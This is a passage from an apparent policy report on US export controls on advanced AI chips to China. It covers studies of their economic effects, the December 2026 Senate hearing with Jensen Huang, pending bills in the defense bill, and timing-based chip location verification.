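| Yu and colleagues | Publicly traded companies, 2010 to 2017 | Innovation down in the short run, up in the long run |

The findings probably differ partly because the companies lost different things. Cao and colleagues attribute the whole decline in patents to companies that had worked with inventors in the United States. Losing a research partner can directly reduce a company's inventions, whereas losing a component gives it a reason to invent a substitute.

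Research intensity, usually defined as research spending divided by sales, can also mislead because it rises when sales fall. If a company kept its research budget constant while its sales fell by 14 percent, its research intensity would rise by about 16 percent (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). Given how much revenue listed companies seem to lose, a rise in intensity is weak evidence of extra innovation unless spending rises too.

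#### The 2007 rule

The strongest evidence that controls stimulate Chinese research comes from a study of the 2007 "China Rule", which required licences for certain goods when the exporter knew they had a military use. BIS proposed to cover goods in 77 customs categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported the restricted goods with others that had imported only the dropped goods. This is a better comparison than most because officials had considered restricting both sets of goods.

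The result for patents persisted when the economists matched companies more closely, but the result for research spending was no longer statistically significant. When BIS chose the goods, it considered whether other countries sold them, so companies in the comparison group may have found substitutes more easily.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their related patents by 361 percent, but from a very low base. For every 100 suppliers, the number of related patents rose from about 2 a year to about 9. The economists had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. By then, companies that had succeeded in replacing American goods were more likely to be suppliers, which could exaggerate the effect.

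### Switching suppliers

Listed Chinese companies have found other sources for at least some of what they bought from the United States. Crosignani and colleagues found that these companies formed about 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar companies did, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Investors seem to expect Chinese suppliers to benefit. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48 percent relative to the market after a customer's listing, while American suppliers' shares lost 2.93 percent. New suppliers may sell inferior parts, but these data don't measure quality.

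Trade records show the effects on semiconductors more clearly. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), uses monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024, a period that includes the AI chip rules of October 2022 and November 2023. It compares exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and with exports of unrestricted products to China.

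| Exports to China | Estimated change | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21.6 percent | −39 percent to no change |
| Chipmaking equipment from six other exporters | +66 percent | +38 to +100 percent |

The increase in equipment was worth about $11.45 billion a year. EU exports rose by 139 percent and Japanese exports by 65 percent, which suggests how much extra equipment China may have been able to buy because of the delay in Dutch and Japanese controls. Some Chinese companies were stockpiling before those controls took effect, so part of the increase may be purchases they would otherwise have made later. A stricter version of the calculation, which allows for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products, lowers the estimated increase to about 37 percent.

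The estimate for American chips is weak evidence about Nvidia, because chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China don't count as American exports. Taiwan's own chip exports to China fell by 25.8 percent, but the customs categories don't separate AI chips from many less powerful ones.

### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

R Street, a free-market research institute in Washington, argues that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance while depriving American companies of money for research. It notes that Chinese chipmakers' use of domestic equipment rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. The studies support parts of this argument, since they show that American suppliers lost revenue and that listed companies turned to Chinese suppliers.

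The main reply is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the chip controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a Chinese government plan called for it in 2006, and that the equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The 2006 plan also makes the evidence from the 2007 rule harder to interpret. If the plan gave more support to the industries that used the restricted goods, their patents would have risen even without the rule. Liu and colleagues found that patents unrelated to the restricted goods also rose by 42 percent, which could mean that companies adapted broadly or that they were already in favoured industries. Private companies accounted for most of the response, which is some evidence against a purely state-driven explanation.

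The controls probably sped up Chinese chipmakers' adoption of domestic equipment, a goal that predates them, but none of the studies shows by how much. Before the controls, a Chinese chipmaker could ignore official encouragement to buy domestic machines and buy a better American one. Losing that option gives it a commercial reason to work with a domestic supplier, whose machines can then improve with use. Another CSIS analysis, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, concludes that faster adoption of domestic equipment has been the controls' main effect.

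Patents and market shares also don't measure advanced chip production. A company can patent an improvement to a machine without being able to make thousands of advanced chips on it, and a 35 percent market share can consist mostly of simpler equipment. Huawei's AI chip output is a more relevant measure, and it is about 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. The controls could therefore encourage a Chinese equipment industry and still keep China short of AI chips for years.

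### What the comparisons cannot settle

BIS often puts technologically important companies on the Entity List, and Beijing has reason to support the same companies. Suppose a company's sales would have grown by 30 percent because of new state contracts, but a listing reduced the growth to 15 percent. If similar unlisted companies grew by 10 percent, a study comparing them would report a gain of 5 percentage points when the true effect was a loss of 15. Matching companies by their past growth does not solve this problem if the state support is new.

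Other policies changed in the same years. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that American tariffs reduced Chinese patent filings. If listed companies depended more on American customers than comparison companies did, researchers could mistake the effect of the tariffs for an effect of the list.

Most of the samples also end too early to test the AI chip rules. Albertson and colleagues have data up to 2024, but they needed three years of results after each listing, which excludes the most recently listed companies. Longer samples would not fully solve the problem, because the AI chip rules apply to every company in China and leave no unrestricted Chinese companies to compare with.

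## What Congress has been told and what it proposes

Economists have no clean way to test the AI chip rules, so Congress has had to judge them from company records, testimony and letters, often supplied by people with a stake in the rules. Lawmakers have attached their main proposals to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December, and both chambers then had to pass it.

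### Evidence from hearings and letters

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In May 2025 Huang had denied there was any evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

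The admission carries some weight because evidence of smuggling could lead to tighter controls on Nvidia's sales. But Hsu's guilty plea had already established that smuggling happens, and the admission doesn't help determine which estimate of its scale is more accurate.

Huang's prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more guarded. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The legal standard is stricter. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that an exporter is also liable for what it had reason to know, and that BIS tells sellers in its guidance not to "self-blind" by avoiding information about a buyer. Huang's statement also covers only Nvidia's own sales, not those of server makers and resellers.

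Huang also had a personal interest in part of his testimony, because senators questioned him about his previously undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He said he had never given her confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia's records would be better evidence than his recollection, and Scott said he would demand that the company preserve them.

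The House Select Committee on China can investigate but can't send bills to the House floor. In January 2026 its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, said Nvidia's records showed the company's engineers helping DeepSeek train models more efficiently on H800 chips. He acknowledged that there was no public sign at the time of the help that China's military used DeepSeek's technology. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until late 2023, so the records are good evidence of what the first chip thresholds allowed, but not of smuggling.

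A senator's letter mostly contains questions and allegations, so its value as evidence depends on the answer. Senator Warren's letter to GAO led to a legal decision on the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator Cantwell's letter challenged Lutnick over the delay in restricting Megaspeed. Her Commerce Committee oversees his department, so she can press him for answers, but she can't move an export control bill through her committee because the Banking Committee handles that area of law.

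Mollman and Feldman report that the Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could then ask him under oath whether and when the End-User Review Committee voted on Megaspeed. His department's joint statement with the Justice Department left this out.

### Agreement about China, disagreement about blame

Members of both parties want to keep the best American chips from China. The House passed a bill on remote access 369 to 22 in January 2026, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March. At the December hearing, Scott said that senators were "of one mind" on national security. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said she had not met an American of either party who wanted China's military to use American AI.

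Scott and Warren differ over who is responsible. Scott's opening statement was about whether companies could be trusted without permanent oversight. Warren also asked "why our government let him do that", and alleged that Huang's friends in the Trump administration stood to profit from chip sales. She wants the next Congress to set wider limits on AI development, which many Republicans who support chip controls would oppose.

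Some Republicans have nevertheless put pressure on their own administration. Brian Mast published its chip licence approvals in November, and the Republican-led Banking Committee authorized the subpoena for Lutnick. At the hearing, Republican senators Katie Britt and Pete Ricketts challenged Huang's judgment and credibility, although President Trump publicly supported him. Huang said Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. On chips, the division between Congress and the White House may now matter more than party divisions.

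Supporters of stricter controls also cite public opinion. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said a survey showed that over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that when asked directly, 57 percent favoured strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, slightly fewer than Banks said, and 36 percent opposed them. The figure above 60 percent was 64 percent, and it came from a broader question about whether chip trade policy should put denying China a military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad.

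### Enforce, relax or bargain

#### Enforce harder

Scott argued for enforcement: "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." The argument is more defensible if it accepts that some chips will always get through. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large networks. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check smugglers can evade is still worth having if evading it raises their costs.

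On this view, China's shortage of computing power is a sign that the controls work where officials apply them, and leaks are a reason to apply them better. But enforcement can't do everything its supporters ask. Scott listed remote access alongside smuggling, but much of that access was probably lawful before November 2026, so more investigators would not have stopped it.

#### Relax the controls

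Huang told senators that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's and write software for them. Their money helps Huawei improve, and it may later compete with Nvidia in other countries. Critics say smugglers still supply the buyers that worry Washington most. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, opposed adding chip controls to the defense bill, arguing that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

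The complaints about smuggling and lost sales partly conflict. Nvidia sold the chips that are smuggled, so smuggling does not take away its market. Nvidia loses customers when they switch to Chinese chips, which they have less need to do if smuggled Nvidia chips are easy to get. The argument for relaxing the controls is stronger if it relies only on customers switching to Chinese chips.

Even then, the argument for sales holds only if they would slow China's efforts to replace American chips. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling H200s helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but does not appear to change China's push for its own chips. They wrote in February 2026, before any of the chips had arrived, so they were judging Beijing's policy rather than the effect of the sales. Huang could reply that a Chinese company with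 enough H200s would buy fewer Ascends regardless of Beijing's policy. That may be true, but Beijing has kept most of the H200s out.

Huang also said that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He did not ask for unrestricted trade, and his position is compatible with selling China chips a generation behind the best, as BIS has allowed since January 2026.

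#### Keep the controls adjustable

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the restriction on Nvidia's H20 had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. American manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths, and the United States can offer to loosen its controls in return for supplies, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. A control that only Congress can lift is much less useful in such a bargain. Adjustable controls also let officials respond as they learn more about the policy's uncertain effects.

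Bargaining over export controls gives China a reason to threaten new restrictions of its own, since it can trade them for American concessions. The effects can also be hard to reverse, because the United States can reimpose a suspended rule but can't recover the chips that China bought in the meantime. Suspending a rule on future listings therefore does less lasting damage than approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

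### The bills and the gaps they would close

| Gap | Bill and leading sponsors | Votes and other steps |
|---|---|---|
| The administration can loosen chip controls quickly | AI OVERWATCH Act: Mast (R), Banks (R) | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2, January 2026; in the defense bill, according to Banks |
| Officials lose track of chips after export | Chip Security Act: Tom Cotton (R), Bill Huizenga (R), Bill Foster (D) | House Foreign Affairs Committee, unanimous, March 2026; probably in the defense bill |
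| Export law mostly does not cover rented computing power | Remote Access Security Act: Mike Lawler (R) | House, 369–22, January 2026 |
| Allied companies can sell China equipment that American ones can't | MATCH Act: Michael Baumgartner (R) | Introduced in 2026 |
| Insiders have little reason to report smuggling | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act: Mike Rounds (R), Mark Warner (D) | Introduced in April 2025 |
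| BIS can put off listing a company | Bill for a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days: Ricketts (R) | BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 |
| BIS has too few staff | Annual appropriations | House and Senate versions not yet law in early December |

The defense bill matters because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the chip measures needed. He first backed them on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes lawmakers' support for the package to fresh criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance. The bills had been in preparation for months, so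 the hearing affected their timing more than their content.

Faisal counts three export control bills in the package. Banks said the defense bill included his measure, along with export control legislation from Cotton, Ricketts and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. The Chip Security Act is very likely one of the three bills, because Cotton introduced it in the Senate and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) had named it in November as one of three candidates.

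Negotiators can still drop a popular measure from a final bill, as they did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The Senate had included the act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, in its version of the defense bill. Any chip bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

#### Congressional control of chip sales

Mast's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would let congressional committees review and block licences for advanced chips, much as they review arms sales. Banks got the measure into the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026) and into the negotiated bill in December (WBIW, *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA*, 2026). Faisal says the measure's main effect would be to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern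 for at least 18 months.

BIS already blocks exports of these chips to China, so the ban would have no immediate effect on Chinese buyers. It would stop the administration from reversing that policy as quickly as it did with the H200. If the period starts on enactment in December 2026, it will run until at least June 2028. By then Nvidia will probably have replaced Blackwell with faster chips, and the pressure to sell the older ones will be greater. The ban would not address smuggling and would leave the H200 under case-by-case review.

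#### Remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that export control law covers. BIS's November rule controls the supply of chips to data centers, so a Chinese company might avoid it by splitting its rentals among unconnected sites. The act would give BIS authority over rentals, so BIS could write a rule based on the total one customer rents across all sites.

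The act would let BIS write such a rule but does not contain one. Given how long the last rule took, a law that set a deadline would close the gap more reliably. BIS would also depend on cloud companies to identify customers, who may rent through subsidiaries or intermediaries.

#### Chipmaking equipment

The MATCH Act would address the differences between American, Japanese and Dutch controls by pressing allies to adopt matching restrictions, and by extending American controls to their companies' machines if they did not. In October 2025 the House Select Committee reported that Chinese companies had bought about $38 billion of equipment from five leading American, Japanese and Dutch makers in 2024. Most of those sales were legal, and many were of machines to make ordinary chips, so the figure is a better measure of China's dependence on foreign machines than of evasion.

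The controls get their force from that dependence, but to use it fully, the United States would need to claim more authority over foreign companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments might respond by cooperating less on other matters. American toolmakers would lose fewer sales to foreign rivals, which is one reason they may prefer common rules to the current ones.

#### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that insiders helped deceive the company's own auditors. An employee who noticed such a scheme could tell BIS more than an inspector would learn from a visit.

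For a $36 million fine like Bosch's, the reward would be $3.6 million to $10.8 million. But the reward depends on what BIS can collect, so someone who exposed a front company with only $1 million in the bank could receive at most $300,000, however many chips the company had shipped. The scheme would work best against established companies, unless BIS could also pay rewards from money it recovered in other cases.

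#### Listing decisions and money

Ricketts's bill would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days, but BIS listed the company first. A deadline for one company would not have helped with the 100 or so others that the End-User Review Committee had reportedly approved. For those, Congress would have to set a deadline for BIS to publish the committee's decisions.

The defense bill can't provide the budget increase that BIS has requested, because that increase depends on a separate appropriations bill. If Congress passes the new controls but delays the money, BIS will have more rules to enforce with much the same staff.

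### Checking where a chip is

The most novel proposal is to make chips help prove where they are. In 2025 officials were already secretly putting location trackers in high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a box can reveal a diverted shipment, but it can't locate the chips once someone has unpacked them.

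#### How a signal's timing limits distance

An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key. To check the chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a new random number, the chip signs the number with the key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nobody can sign the reply without the key, so the signal has to travel to the chip and back.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal covers the distance twice, so:

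maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal travels through ordinary fiber at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives over such fiber 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. The chip may be much closer, because computers and network equipment add delay.

Suppose a buyer in Mumbai sends its chips on to Moscow, about 5,000 kilometres away. Even over a perfectly straight fiber, a signal from a server in Mumbai would take at least 50 milliseconds to reach the chips and return. A chip still near Mumbai could reply in well under 10. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report of a similar case, in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

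The smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but that only makes it fail the test. Making it seem closer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fiber and fast connections could do this, because they can be faster than the ordinary internet routes a careless verifier might assume. Radio links and some newer fibers also carry signals at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres.

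#### The trouble with slow replies

An honest owner's chip sometimes answers slowly because a network is busy. If the verifier accepts slower replies to avoid accusing such owners, smugglers can use the extra time to relay the signal over a longer distance. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond allows about 100 more kilometres of fiber.

This matters most near a border. Hanoi is about 330 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a server in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's reply within about 3 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Nanning. For an occasional check, the server can send many requests and use the fastest reply, because network delays never make a distant chip seem closer. That solves much of the problem if a chip at its declared location can sometimes reply fast enough.

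Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the processor, so that the signal avoids the owner's computers and the public internet. In their simulations, the delay on ordinary 5G varied too much for the system to reject every reply relayed from less than 2,000 kilometres away. With a low-delay version of 5G, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds and the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. But they simulated only a single device on an otherwise idle network. The design also needs new hardware, so it can't help with chips already in use.

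#### What the studies recommend

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that timing checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export enforcement. Researchers have since built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald, also published by the institute, cite a cost of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. At $40,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy about 310 chips.

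Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically. Only physical inspections and timing checks met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. Nobody knows how real smugglers would respond, so the assumptions behind the scenarios matter more than their number. But the result held across varied assumptions, which is good evidence that timing checks would be cheaper.

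The two groups disagree about asking owners to mail in chips for inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. They rate this as highly effective, while the CSET researchers think mail-in inspections are not secure enough. A smuggler might put the requested serial number on another chip, so staff would need to test the chip's key as well as read its label.

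If those tests were reliable, BIS would not need many requests. Suppose an owner had diverted 10 percent of a large order. The chance that 30 random requests would include at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.9^30 = about 96 percent

Owners would lose the use of few chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that one American supercomputing center already replaces about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s each year because of faults. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, and foreign resellers would have to keep it up to date.

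#### What Nvidia's software does

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. A year later Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling.

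The software is voluntary, and the chip's operator can disable or remove it, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. It can help an honest company notice that an employee or reseller has moved some of its chips, but a smuggler would not use it. If nearly all honest operators used the software, BIS could treat its absence as a warning sign, but an optional product may never become that common.

Accounts also differ on whether Nvidia could meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. There is no written record of those conversations, and Nvidia did not comment. Both accounts could be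 true, because building a location check is easier than making one work reliably on every chip in every country. The working H100 prototype supports Foster's account insofar as it shows that a check can be built.

#### Privacy, security and reliability

A timing check shows that a chip is within some distance of a server but reveals little about what the chip is doing, and the verifier doesn't need to see the owner's data or models. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the checks protect privacy and would let BIS approve more exports, because officials would not have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. A central register of owners would be more sensitive than timing checks because it could reveal how much computing power each company has.

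Foreign buyers may distrust chips with built-in controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Nvidia has warned that a built-in "kill switch" would give hackers a way to attack the chips. Nvidia's objection is serious for a system that can shut a chip down, like the one Rajaraman and colleagues propose, but weaker for a check that only measures a reply. Even so, any new software can contain flaws, and a hacker who took over one of the trusted servers could falsify its measurements.

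Even a small error rate could overwhelm BIS. If one honest chip in a thousand failed a check, checking a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms, compared with the 1,840 end-use checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. Repeating the check would remove most of these false alarms if the failures were independent. Failures caused by a network fault across a whole data center would not be independent, but BIS could recognize them more easily because all the chips would fail at once.

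Timing checks also can't locate a chip that is switched off, in transit or in a warehouse. BIS could require owners to connect new chips by a certain date and investigate any that didn't connect. Some smugglers would still have weeks or months before anyone noticed.

The checks also can't identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to doubt that location checks will solve the remote access problem, but they could still help against smuggling, where the location itself shows that something is wrong.

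#### What the Chip Security Act would require

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, and the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Press accounts often describe the bill as a tracking law, but it would not require electronic tracking. Timing checks and periodic inspections would both qualify, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Newsroom America also lists company attestations among the options.

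That flexibility is useful if timing checks prove unreliable in some places, but it also lets Commerce choose a method that smugglers have already defeated. Most of the prosecuted schemes used false paperwork, so another signed statement would add little. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which could give owners time to prepare. They could use that time to set up replica servers like those in the Super Micro case.

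Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so if the committee's version became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to use any mechanism until December 2027. The requirement would apply to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Chips already running in a foreign data center would not need a mechanism unless someone moved or sold them, although Nvidia could add timing checks to some of them sooner through a software update.
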